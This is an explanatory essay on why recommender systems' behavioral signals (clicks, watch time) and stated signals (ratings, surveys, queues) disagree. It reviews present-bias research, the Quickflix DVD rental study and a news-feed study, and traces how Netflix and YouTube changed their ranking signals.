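# The gap between what people say they want and what they choose in recommender systems

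## How recommender systems read what people want

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as films, videos or posts, for each user. Such systems produce Netflix's home page, the Facebook and Instagram feeds, and YouTube's column of suggested videos. To choose items well, the software needs evidence of what each person wants, but evidence from the same person can easily conflict. Suppose a subscriber to a film service saves a documentary on Wednesday to watch at the weekend. On Saturday evening she scrolls past it and watches an action film to the end. The service now has a record of her plan, which supports recommending more documentaries, and a record of her choice, which supports recommending more action films.

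The records don't show why she saved the documentary but watched the action film. She may have been too tired on Saturday for anything demanding, in which case the service can learn little from the action film about what she wants on other evenings. Or she may have saved the documentary mostly because she would like to be someone who watches documentaries. Researchers discuss cases like hers as a gap between stated and revealed preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes this as the gap between what users say they want and value and what their behavior suggests.

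### From millions of items to one screen

Platforms keep many details of their recommender systems private, but the general design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced it together from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same sequence of steps on all the large platforms.

The system first gathers candidates. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules, and a fast, rough model cuts the rest, possibly millions of items, to around 500 that the user might want, though the number varies. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code that the social network X (formerly Twitter) published in 2025 and found about 1,700 posts at this stage, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow.

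For each candidate, the system then uses past behavior to estimate the probability that the user will click on it, like it, comment on it, share it and so on. X's default model makes 15 such predictions per post. Engagement is the behavior that a platform counts as use of an item, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan reduces the logic of these predictions to the question of how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions are rough. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and users on TikTok with a little more than one in twenty.

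Next the system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results into a ranking score and sorts the candidates by that score. It then makes some adjustments before showing the user the top of the list. For example, X's code lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and many platforms break up runs of similar items.

Finally, the system uses the user's response to the items on the screen as training data for its next predictions. This data is hard to interpret because people pay more attention to items near the top. If the service had put the documentary in the first slot on Saturday and the action film in the ninth, she might have chosen differently. Her choice partly reflects the service's earlier prediction, and engineers have to separate that influence from her own preferences.

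The models used in this sequence change quickly. In its description of the code it released in May, X (2026) reports that a model derived from the large language model Grok now ranks everything in the feed. The candidates still come from both accounts the user follows and accounts she doesn't.

### Before, during and after the choice

A behavioral signal is a record of what a user did, such as a click, a like or minutes watched. A stated signal is something the user says about items or her own wishes, such as a survey answer, a rating, an entry in a queue or an instruction. The timing of a signal also matters.

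Some signals come before the choice, including queue entries such as the saved documentary, follows, and instructions. Most user controls, meaning settings or written instructions that tell the system what to show, are also of this kind. Instagram's Your Algorithm control shows users the interests the system has inferred and lets them remove some and add others. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it at Meta, Instagram's owner. When 393 users reviewed their inferred interests, they rated about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% reflected things they had viewed without any personal interest. These made up only about one in twenty of all entries, but they are clear cases of behavior misleading the system about the person.

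Recommender systems record clicks, watch time and skips as users choose, so the data accumulates with no extra effort from them. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the videos offered, leaves records on over half a million videos. Surveys collect far less data. In 2016, YouTube's researchers gave this difference in volume as their reason for training their model on completed views instead of thumbs-up buttons or survey answers.

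Likes are a borderline case, since a user may well mean something by one. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) still count them as engagement in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They do so because, unlike a control, a like doesn't directly set what the feed will show, and because other users can see it.

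Ratings, survey answers and regret come after the choice. In an item-level survey, the platform asks about one item it just showed the user, such as whether a video was worth their time. Platforms ask about only a small random sample of views, so the answers are scarce, but a small group of very active users doesn't supply most of them, as often happens with clicks and controls. Regret usually goes unrecorded unless someone asks about it.

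Signals from different moments often disagree. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the topics that 698 news readers had listed as interests with the topics they clicked on. For 77% of the readers, the most-clicked topic was on the list. That sounds high until one shuffles the lists at random, which still gives a match for 62%. The overlap between the full set of stated topics and the set of most-clicked ones averaged 0.23, on a scale where 1 means that the two sets are identical; shuffled lists gave 0.16. So the lists carry real information, though not a great deal of it. On Instagram the disagreement runs through the behavioral signals themselves. Guo and colleagues found that users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had declared, against 9.90% of the others, yet spent 10% less time on each matching video. (The comparison is between two sets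 of videos and not a randomized experiment, so the videos may differ in other ways, such as length.)

Stated signals can also conflict with one another. A person may say she expects to like a film, then rate it poorly after seeing it. MovieLens, a film-rating site, asked members how they expected to rate films they had not yet watched. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, matched 551 of these forecasts with ratings that the same members entered at least a day later. Forecasts and ratings correlated at 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and differed by 0.61 stars on average. This suggests that people know a fair amount about their own taste but still misjudge many individual films. Some of the difference is noise, since the same person may rate the same film differently on two occasions, and some presumably reflects what people learned by watching. A platform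 that relies on what people say still has to decide whether the forecast or the later rating counts for more. It also has to get people to respond, and MovieLens members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered.

### Should items, want items and present bias

Psychologists would call the two films in the example a should item and a want item. People value a should item mainly for its long-term benefit and a want item mainly for immediate enjoyment. In *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman review the research on conflicts between the two. They also looked for this conflict in the records of a film rental service.

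A more exact definition uses utility, the economist's word for how much good something does a person by her own lights. Of two options, the want option gives more utility now, and the should option gives more utility over all later periods combined. The labels are therefore relative, so a costume drama might be the should option beside an action film and the want option beside a lecture on tax law. Either option can give more utility in total. If an action film is a great pleasure and a documentary is only mildly instructive, a person who picks the action film has made no mistake.

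Present bias could explain why she would rank the films one way on Wednesday and the other way on Saturday. It means giving extra weight to immediate rewards, so that a choice for now differs from the same choice made for later. The term goes back to O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Under their definition, quoted in Economics Help's *Present bias*, a person comparing two future moments gives the earlier one more relative weight as it gets closer.

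A standard model of present bias multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by some fraction. In an invented example, the fraction is one half, the action film is worth 6 on the night and nothing afterwards, and the documentary is worth 3 on the night and 5 over the following weeks.

- On Wednesday all of this lies in the future, so she halves everything. The action film comes to 3 and the documentary to (3 + 5)/2 = 4. She saves the documentary.
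- On Saturday the night's enjoyment counts in full. The action film comes to 6 and the documentary to 3 + 5/2 = 5.5. She watches the action film.

Only the date has changed between the two days, not the value of either film or the fraction. But this switch doesn't prove present bias, because tiredness or a bad review on Friday would produce the same two records. Present bias also doesn't imply that she deceived herself on Wednesday. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who don't foresee their self-control problems, from sophisticated people, who do. A sophisticated subscriber might save the documentary with a fair idea of what she will choose on Saturday.

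There are two answers to what she really prefers, her revealed preference and her considered preference. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. By that standard she prefers the action film, at least on Saturdays. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, trace the platforms' use of clicks and watch time to this idea from economics. A considered preference is what a person endorses on reflection, before or after the moment of choice.

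People can state a preference without considering it, since they can tick a survey box with no more thought than they give to a click. Barua and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which a user can produce on demand, from "reflective" (considered) preferences, which emerge as she keeps thinking about her goals and how she wants to spend her time. Kim and colleagues treat a stated preference as a proxy for what someone would choose after careful thought, and proxies sometimes fail. People can also reflect on the preference itself. Ashton and Franklin (2022) give the example of a guilty pleasure, where a person enjoys a certain film but wishes that he didn't. His watch time would show that he enjoys the film but not that he wishes he didn't.

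Defining the kinds of preference doesn't settle which one a recommender should serve. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argued that we can't tell what a person wants, or what is best for her, by watching her choices. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, summarizes their article. Khosrowi and Beck argue in *Like It or Not* (2026) that the problem is more basic, because recommender research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and so no clear idea of which preferences bear on welfare.

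### What the weights decide

A platform has to put numbers into its ranking score before that argument is settled. A simple score might have two terms, the probability that the user watches a video and the probability that she would say in a survey that it was worth her time. Platforms train models to predict survey answers much as they predict clicks.

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{watch}} \times P(\text{watch}) + w_{\text{survey}} \times P(\text{worth the time})$$

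A recommender can score videos by a weighted sum of the chance that a user will watch and the chance that the user will call the video worth the time in a survey. Suppose these chances are 0.8 and 0.3 for video A, and 0.5 and 0.7 for video B. With a watch weight of 1 and a survey weight of 0, A ranks first, by 0.8 to 0.5. If both weights are 1, B ranks first, by 1.2 to 1.1. The scores are equal when 0.8 + 0.3*r* = 0.5 + 0.7*r*, where *r* is the survey weight divided by the watch weight, so B ranks first whenever *r* is above 0.75.

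The four probabilities do not determine the weight *r*. Two engineers could agree on all four but choose different weights, and so put different videos at the top of the screen, because one thinks the platform should supply what people will watch and the other thinks it should supply what they will be glad to have watched.

Outsiders rarely see how much weight platforms give each reaction. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's published code lists 30 ranking weights, but all of them default to zero and the company doesn't publish the values it uses. The code therefore shows which reactions the system predicts, but not how it weights them. A file that accompanied the 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and 150 times if the post's author engaged with the reply. According to leaked documents discussed in Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Facebook once gave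 a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and in 2020 cut the reshare weight to 1.5. A large weight doesn't necessarily give a reaction a large influence on ranking, though. If users reply far less often than they like, the predicted probability of a reply is small, so it takes a large weight to make it matter.

A platform could use its data to look for the weights that maximize retention, meaning whether users come back on later days. Cunningham and colleagues report that this is hard to do and that practitioners have no agreed method. Experiments have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few of the possible combinations, and records of ordinary use confuse the effect of the weights with differences between users. Better statistics would help with these problems but would still only find the weights that bring people back. A subscriber who has given up saving documentaries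 and returns every evening for another action film counts as a success by that measure, whether or not she is happy about it.

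## Do people queue one thing and watch another?

The subscriber who saved a documentary and then watched an action film is an invented case. If present bias is common, data on many subscribers and films should show that people put off serious films more often than light ones. A large number of swaps wouldn't be enough to show present bias, because people also swap films for other reasons, such as a wrong guess about a film or a visit from a friend who has already seen it. Those reasons should delay light films about as often as serious ones.

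### Films for tonight and films for later

The best-known experiment on this used video rentals. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose among 24 films. Some were "highbrow", such as *Schindler's List* and *The Piano*, and some were "lowbrow", such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and *Mrs. Doubtfire*. People watched the films they picked. Some participants chose several films at once, to watch on different days, while others chose one film at a time.

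Bushong's lecture slides, *Applications of Present Bias* (2022), report that 66% of people choosing a film for the same night picked a lowbrow one. The share was 37% for a film to watch seven days later and 29% for one to watch fourteen days later. The rest picked highbrow films.

Other retellings differ in the details. A blog post about a lecture, *four weddings and discount rate* (2009), gives the lowbrow share for the same night as about 60%, with the proportions roughly reversed for a week later. In an account excerpted in The Washington Times (2010), people watched the second film after two days and the third two days after that. The direction is the same in all of them, but the difference in dates matters for estimating how far ahead people start to choose more serious films.

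Part of the effect may come from a taste for variety. Read and colleagues predicted that people who chose several films at once would mix the two kinds more than people who chose one at a time, and they did. Someone may add *Schindler's List* to a set of three simply because the other two are comedies. But a taste for variety doesn't explain why people would leave such films for the later dates, as the shares by delay suggest they did. Both predictions held again in a second experiment, which replaced the films with lottery tickets, some with an instant prize and some for a later draw.

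The films don't fit one part of the theory well. Read and colleagues define a vice as something that brings a small reward now but a large loss later, and it is hard to say what large loss would follow from watching *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. Hunt Stilwell raised this doubt in an email that Farrell (2004) published in *More on Netflix*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. Stilwell could think only of wasted time, and wasn't sure that was enough. The terms "should item" and "want item" avoid the problem because they compare only when each film's benefits arrive.

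A harder problem is that people without present bias could produce shares like these if they were uncertain about their future preferences, a possibility Bushong raises with his students. Suppose that people are tired on half of all evenings and value the films as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Comedy | Serious drama |
|---|---|---|
| On a tired evening | 6 | 2 |
| On a fresh evening | 4 | 9 |
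| Average | 5 | 5.5 |

People choosing for tonight know how they feel, so the tired half pick the comedy and the fresh half pick the drama. They don't know how they will feel in two weeks, so for that date they all pick the drama, which is better on average. The share choosing the comedy falls from 50% to zero, although nobody gives extra weight to immediate rewards. People depart from the plan on the night only because they have better information. Choosing each evening also serves them better, giving them 7.5 on average, against 5.5 if they always stuck to the drama.

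A person can give priority to present enjoyment without being present-biased. Ericson and Laibson call the large class of models of this priority "present-focused preferences" and treat present bias as one special case. In some of the other models, a person's preferences don't reverse as the date of a choice comes closer.

Read and colleagues ended by asking whether people come closer to what they "really" want when they choose films all at once or one at a time. Their experiments showed that people choose differently under the two procedures. Deciding which choices to trust would require more evidence, such as how people felt about each film afterwards.

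### Four months of DVD rentals

Several of Farrell's readers had quit Netflix, which then sent out DVDs by post, because serious films sat unwatched in their living rooms. One wrote that at the end of a long day he had often rejected subtitled classics for "bloody shlock", to his "enduring regret". Another agreed that serious films stayed longer in her apartment, but said she watched far more of them than before she joined. These anecdotes can't show how common it is to put off watching serious films, or for how long people do it.

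Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, measured this gap using records from Quickflix, the second-largest online DVD rental company in Australia. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee and could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked, without late fees. Each customer kept an ordered queue of films, and the company posted the next one whenever a disc came back. Customers were therefore planning for later when they queued a film, and deciding what to watch now when they picked from the discs at home. The records cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals between March and June 2006. On average, customers kept a disc for 12 days.

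The researchers needed a measure of how serious each film was. They borrowed ratings from an earlier project in which 145 American volunteers had each rated 60 films on two scales from 1 to 7, one for how much each was a "should" film and one for how much it was a "want" film. They subtracted the want rating from the should rating to get a should-minus-want score. Only 500 of the rated films were among the 17,258 in Quickflix's library, so the researchers used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how much each characteristic of a film added to its score. They then used those estimates to score the whole library.

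A documentary label added 1.95 points to a film's score, and a horror label subtracted 1.01. Older films scored higher. *Kokoda Frontline*, an Oscar-winning war documentary from 1942, scored highest, and *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film from 1991, scored lowest.

These scores are rough. On average, fewer than nine volunteers rated each of the 500 films, and the regression accounts for 44% of the variation in the films' average scores. The volunteers could also earn a $10 bonus for staying close to the average rating, which might have led them to guess what others would say. To check this, Milkman and colleagues had five research assistants rate the same films without a bonus, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.68. This suggests that people broadly agree on which films are worthy, but the scores don't account for customers whose tastes differ. For someone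 who watches war documentaries for fun, *Kokoda Frontline* is a want film.

The main result concerns how long customers kept each disc. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\log(\text{days kept}) = 0.0206 \times \text{score} + \text{other factors}$$

The same customer kept a film about 2% longer, or roughly six hours on a 12-day rental, when its score was one standard deviation nearer the "should" end. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the films' scores are spread. The comparison accounts for other factors, including the customer, the date, the film's length and its place in the queue.

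The effect looks larger when the films compared are at the extremes. By this estimate, a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% (about 1.5 days) longer than the lowbrow *Alien vs. Predator*. But at 2% per standard deviation, two films have to be between seven and eight standard deviations apart to differ by 17%, and few pairs of films in anyone's queue are that different.

Milkman and colleagues also ran a test closer to the case of the documentary and the action film. They found 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had queued one after the other and, judging by the dates, could have had at home together. They counted a reversal when the customer returned the film lower in the queue first. Customers reversed 13.3% of the pairs in which the film listed first had the higher should-minus-want score, and 11.3% of the pairs in which it had the lower score. After adjusting for film length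 and differences between customers, the gap is 1.3 percentage points.

Most of these reversals would have happened without any lean toward light films. Customers reversed about 800 of the 6,019 pairs with the more serious film first. At the lower rate of 11.3%, they would have reversed about 680, so the lean accounts for around 120 of the 1,478 reversals in the data. TechRadar's headline, *DVD renters choose high brow but watch low brow*, describes a much bigger effect, even though customers kept the original order in almost 87% of the pairs with the more serious film first.

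A documentary label raised a film's should-minus-want score more than any other label, yet customers kept documentaries only about 1% longer than otherwise similar films, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They kept foreign films about 5% longer. Some of the delay may have less to do with a film's long-term value than with the effort of reading subtitles after work. That would still fit present bias, since the effort is immediate, but it would make "should" a slightly misleading name for the films people put off.

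### How far to trust the small numbers

The data could hide a larger effect. Quickflix knew when it posted a disc and when it got the disc back, but not when anyone watched it. The researchers assumed that each disc spent one day in the post, which is almost certainly too short, so in some pairs the customer had probably watched the first film before the second arrived and could not have watched them in the other order. These pairs dilute the result, and the estimate grows if one assumes slower post. The researchers kept the one-day assumption because a longer one could have exaggerated the effect if it was wrong.

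Customers can also put off a film before it ships. One of Farrell's readers pointed out that people move demanding films down the queue, where some never reach the top, and move a light film into first place just before the next shipment. The Quickflix analysis covers only films the company sent, so it doesn't capture this kind of delay.

Other features could make it look as if people put off watching a film when they didn't. Someone may watch a serious film on the first evening and then lend it to a friend, or return a disc after three weeks without having watched it. Milkman and colleagues considered whether people kept should films longer because they liked them more. If so, customers would presumably rent such films more often, but they rented them slightly less often. The delay was also over 30% larger among the 200 most popular films, so it doesn't come from obscure titles that few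 people wanted.

The researchers estimated the delay separately for 3,915 customers and found that 55% kept more serious films longer. This doesn't mean that 55% of customers have present bias, because each estimate is based on only about 26 rentals and is noisy. If seriousness made no difference, about half the estimates would still be positive. A share of 55% could reflect a slight delay in nearly all customers or a marked one in a minority. The average delay in these separate estimates was more than twice as large as in the main one, but they leave out customers with few rentals.

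Together, these findings are good evidence that people put off serious films a little. The delay may well be longer than the six hours or so that the main estimate implies, but it would have to be many times longer to be as large as the *Schindler's List* experiment suggests.

### Keeping a film for the right mood

Customers can have a sensible reason to leave a serious film on the shelf. They may be in the mood for one only now and then, and Quickflix typically needed two days to exchange a disc, so they had to have the film at home already to watch it on the right evening. Quickflix charged no late fees, so keeping the disc only took up one of a customer's three slots. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". A customer who holds a documentary for a month for this reason may be managing her evenings well, like the people in the invented example who picked a comedy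 when they were tired.

Milkman and colleagues surveyed 121 people who had at some time rented a "should" film before a "want" film but returned the "want" film first. Of these, 64.5% said the "want" film was more appealing at the time, 31.4% said they were saving the "should" film for when they were in the mood, and 4.1% said they kept the "should" film longer because they liked it so much.

The 64.5% that the researchers read as support for present bias is weak evidence, because a light film is also more appealing to a tired person who has no present bias. The 31.4% are also hard to interpret because, as the researchers note, people who keep a film for a certain mood may be wrong about how often they will be in that mood.

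Their main argument against option value is that if keeping serious films for weeks were sensible, customers would have no reason to do it less as they gained experience, whereas if it were procrastination, they might notice and correct it. The delay did shrink with experience. It was about 2.1% per standard deviation of seriousness at the average number of rentals since the start of 2006, and about 1.3% at one standard deviation above that average. More experienced customers didn't order lighter films, so they seem to have been getting round to the serious ones sooner.

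But customers with many rentals may be film lovers who never put off serious films much in the first place. Following each customer separately avoids this problem, and Milkman and colleagues did so for 1,900 customers with more than 20 rentals. The delay shrank with experience for 51.4% of them and grew for the other 48.6%. The researchers report this as statistically significant, but they appear to have tested 51.4% against 48.6%. The right comparison is with 50%, the share expected if experience made no difference. Against 50%, a result at least this high would occur by chance about one time in nine.

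The delay fell fastest among the newest customers, who had the most to learn, and this result does favor learning. But learning wouldn't rule out option value. A new subscriber has to find out how often she is in the mood for a documentary, and if it is less often than she thought, it makes sense for her to send the disc back sooner. One of Farrell's readers arranged her queue so that she never had more than one serious film at home. Her rental records would look the same whether she was guarding against procrastination or had worked out how many serious films her moods called for.

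Some of the films in a queue are also mistakes. The MovieLens forecasts showed that people often misjudge films they haven't seen, so a customer who leaves a documentary unwatched may just have realized that she won't like it. The rental analysis doesn't show whether Quickflix's customers enjoyed the serious films once they watched them, or wished they had watched them earlier. Netflix, by contrast, could compare what its users watched with how they rated it.

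### From films to news

In news, a "should" item may be good for the public as well as for the reader. Kim and colleagues tested whether Americans aged 18 to 24 engage with the kinds of news posts they say they want. Participants first had one minute to scroll through and react to a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, with a timer on the screen and instructions to act instinctively. Then they saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers classed half of the posts as low quality because they came from outlets with poor reliability ratings, conspiracy pages or extremely partisan sources. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts than to low-quality ones, but they didn't engage with high-quality posts significantly more.

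The researchers screened out four people who didn't have a gap, so all twenty people in the analysis had one. They wanted to interview people about the gap and took its existence as established by earlier research. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is among young adults.

The recruitment figures suggest that 34 of the 38 people who reached the test had a gap between what they said they wanted and what they chose. How much this means depends on how strict the test was. A participant had a gap if she engaged with low-quality content and then gave that category one coin or less. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each. If the limit applied to each type of post separately, a person with no preference among the posts could easily meet it. If it applied to all the low-quality posts together, it was much harder to meet. Either way, the test counted mismatches in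 only one direction. A participant who ignored a science post in the feed and then gave three coins to a similar one wouldn't count as having a gap on that basis.

The two tasks also measure different things. Someone reacting to a post under time pressure shows what caught her attention, and she may be reacting out of annoyance. Someone handing out coins describes an ideal and has time to think of a respectable answer. One participant said that liking a single conspiracy post had once brought a flood of similar ones. This complaint is about how a platform responded to a like, and it needn't involve any inner conflict.

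Still, many participants reported engaging with posts they didn't endorse, which is closer to a conflict between what people think they should choose and what they want than anything in the Quickflix records. The interviews that followed are less direct evidence. Participants arranged posts from a set of 15 into a feed for an invented user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Their feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random feeds did. But the researchers designed the task to draw out views on what a news feed should contain, and people can hold strong views about that without wanting to read such a feed themselves.

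*When Exposure Is Not Attention*, the audit of a news app, has the advantage of covering six months of ordinary use. Readers' stated and most-clicked topics overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Much of the shortfall from a full match probably comes from the way the overlap is calculated, rather than from readers straying from their intentions.

The overlap is the number of topics that appear both in a reader's list and among her three most-clicked topics, divided by the number that appear in either. A reader who lists eight topics and clicks only on articles about three of them has an overlap of 3/8, or 0.375, even though every click matches her list. Sparse data lowers the figure further. The third of readers with the poorest match had a median of two clicks in six months, compared with eight for the third with the best match. Among readers with at least ten clicks, the average overlap rises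 to 0.31.

The app's layout also matters. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* reports that 65.4% of clicks came through headline sections and only 14.0% through topic pages. A reader who opens a top story about an election hasn't necessarily abandoned her stated interest in science. The app also stored only each reader's current profile, so some readers may have edited their topics after making these clicks.

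The paper concludes that stated interests capture a reader's main orientation better than they capture the breadth of her reading or how it varies with the situation. On this evidence, that explanation is more plausible than a conflict between what readers think they should read and what they want to read. A short list of topics can't precisely describe six months of reading, even for someone who never regrets a click. To find a conflict, we would have to know which topics each reader thinks she ought to follow and check whether her clicks favor other topics. The overlap measure can't detect this, because a reader who lists politics and clicks only on football gets the same score as one who lists football and clicks only on politics.

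## How Netflix, YouTube and Facebook changed the signals they rank by

Netflix, YouTube and Facebook each concluded that the signal they relied on most was misleading. Netflix moved from ratings toward viewing records. YouTube and Facebook started from clicks and other engagement, and later added surveys. The companies' statements are good evidence of what they changed but weaker evidence of why, because companies have an interest in presenting their changes as good for users.

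### Netflix and the "aspirational" ratings

When Netflix sent DVDs by post, it asked customers to rate films from one to five stars and tried to predict how many stars each would give the films they hadn't rated. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a rating was then the company's main evidence that a customer had watched a film.

In 2006 Netflix launched the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to anyone who could make these predictions 10% more accurate. Amatriain's *Big & Personal* (2013) describes the predicted rating as a stand-in for good recommendations that was easier to measure. After a year, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.43% by combining 107 algorithms, and Netflix put the best two into use. It didn't adopt the blend of hundreds of models that won the prize two years later, because the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the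 engineering and the company had by then moved beyond predicting ratings. People also rate inconsistently, which limits how well any model can predict their ratings, and Amatriain notes that the prize's target was close to that limit.

Streaming let Netflix record what members played, when, on which device and for how long, as well as which recommendations they passed over. Carlos Gomez-Uribe, a Netflix vice president, and Xavier Amatriain, an engineering director, discussed the change with Wired in *The Science Behind the Netflix Algorithms That Decide What You'll Watch Next* (2013). Their interview is the first-hand source for the claim that what Netflix users say about their taste is "aspirational".

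Gomez-Uribe said tests had shown that predicted ratings weren't especially useful, but records of what people played were. He explained that people rate films like *Schindler's List* highly but may not want to watch one on a Wednesday night after a long day at work. Amatriain added that "many of the ratings are aspirational rather than reflecting your daily activity". Gomez-Uribe also said that many people tell Netflix they often watch foreign films or documentaries, but don't actually watch them very much.

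Later retellings changed the claim. CinemaBlend's *How Netflix Knows Its Subscribers Better Than We Know Ourselves* quotes the former Google scientist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who applies the word "aspirational" to the films people put in their queues, but Amatriain was talking about ratings. Earlier in his interview, he had described adding a DVD to a queue as a decision with a cost and a delayed reward, unlike streaming, where people who dislike something just switch. Gizmodo attributes both Amatriain's and Gomez-Uribe's remarks to Gomez-Uribe and suggests that people may not even have watched the French art films they gave five stars.

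The difference matters because someone who queues *Schindler's List* and never watches it hasn't done what she planned, while someone who gives it five stars and then plays a silly comedy may be entirely consistent. She can think it the better film without wanting to see it, or anything like it, that evening. Netflix found that ratings are a poor guide to what people will play, which is a good reason not to use them for that purpose but doesn't make them insincere. "Aspirational" is a better description of people who say they often watch documentaries, because viewing records can contradict them. Neither man gave figures for how many such people there were.

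Netflix judged new algorithms by what members did. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe experiments in which the company randomly gave members different versions of the service, typically for two to six months, and compared how much they watched and how many cancelled. They argue that maximizing revenue is close to maximizing the value members get, because the revenue comes from subscriptions that are easy to cancel. But small differences in cancellation rates are hard to detect. If about half the members in a test stay, a difference of 0.1 percentage points only shows up with roughly two million members per version. Netflix therefore also looked at viewing time, which had risen along with retention in earlier tests.

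By these measures, members' opinions about recommendations were often wrong. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that customers ask for as much choice as possible, but a few compelling choices work better. They also compare two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People often think one list is better because it looks more relevant, but the other, which relies more on popularity, did better in testing. "Better" here is defined by what members watched and whether they stayed, so the test couldn't have shown an opinion to be right if it conflicted with their behavior.

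Netflix replaced its star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down in April 2017. The month before, Todd Yellin, the company's vice president of product, had described a large gap between how people rated titles and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). His example was a member who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film.

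Netflix's announcement, *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, gives a different reason for replacing stars with thumbs. Many members thought the stars showed an average of other people's reviews, as on a shopping site, when they actually predicted how much that member would like a title. This confusion could explain some of the gap Yellin described. A member who thinks she is reviewing a film for strangers has reason to rate its merit, whereas a thumbs-up more clearly means she wants similar suggestions.

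In Netflix's tests, thumbs brought in three times as many ratings as stars. More ratings aren't necessarily better, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether someone liked a film or loved it. On the same day, the company replaced the predicted stars beside each title with a "% Match" score, which it said came solely from the member's viewing habits and behavior. It kept using the old star ratings to make suggestions. So Netflix reduced the role of stated signals in 2017 but tried to collect more of them.

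### What Netflix ranks by now

Netflix says on its current help page that the signals it uses include viewing history, ratings, the time of day, the device and how long a member watched each title. New members can pick a few titles they like, but what they watch afterwards will "supersede" those picks. Netflix describes its aim there both as estimating what a member will enjoy and as predicting what she is most likely to watch. The two might differ for the subscriber with the unwatched documentary.

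Netflix's engineers have tried to deal with that difference. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) say their main goal is retention, but they consider it impractical to optimize directly. Instead they train the recommender on a "proxy reward", a number computed from how a member responds to one recommendation, such as whether she plays a series, finishes it and gives it a thumbs-up. They don't use clicks alone because that can promote clickbait. Many responses arrive late or never, so a second model predicts the missing ones, including thumbs ratings, from what the member has done so far. Pan and colleagues often saw a model improve on historical data but do no better, or even worse, in live tests. They usually attributed this to a proxy reward that didn't fully match long-term satisfaction.

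The newest ranker Netflix has described is built on a large language model that reads a member's history as text. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) train it to favor titles that members played for a long time or rated highly. They give more weight to the kinds of engagement that correlated in past data with members returning, exploring more of the catalog or continuing to watch. Other weights serve business goals, such as balancing films, games and live events. In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new ranker beat the existing one by 0.006% on the company's core metric, a tiny but statistically significant gain. Li and colleagues present the new ranker as a first step and don't report that it has replaced the existing one.

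### YouTube: clicks, minutes and stars

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favored videos that attracted views, and a view only required a click. YouTube admitted in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that this had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, for example with suggestive thumbnails, rather than for keeping people watching. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one promising title after another and each time finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. Each of those clicks counted in the video's favor, even though the viewer was disappointed.

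The company responded by favoring videos that increased the time people spent on YouTube, including time on whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow, and total viewing time immediately rose, according to the 2012 statement. Both results would be expected if people had been clicking on videos and abandoning them. Neither shows that viewers were more satisfied, although YouTube inferred this from the extra time.

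YouTube's account of its motives also changed. In 2012 it said that more watching meant happier viewers, more engaged audiences for creators and more opportunities for revenue. It also noted that it was still far from matching the hours that households spent on television. Nine years later, Goodrow explained the decision only by its value to viewers.

Watch time counts every minute equally, whether or not the viewer thinks it was well spent. Goodrow wrote that he had sometimes stayed up watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. To find out which time viewers value, YouTube asks some of them to rate a video they watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

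Most viewers don't answer surveys about most videos, so YouTube trained a model to predict their answers. The company checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. These predictions make up for the scarcity of survey data that had led YouTube's researchers to prefer completed views in 2016, but their accuracy depends on the model.

Valued watchtime uses survey responses to determine which watch time counts, but still measures it in minutes. Suppose a viewer gives four stars to a 40-minute video and five stars to a 5-minute one, and watches both to the end. The longer video contributes eight times as much valued watchtime, although she liked the shorter one more.

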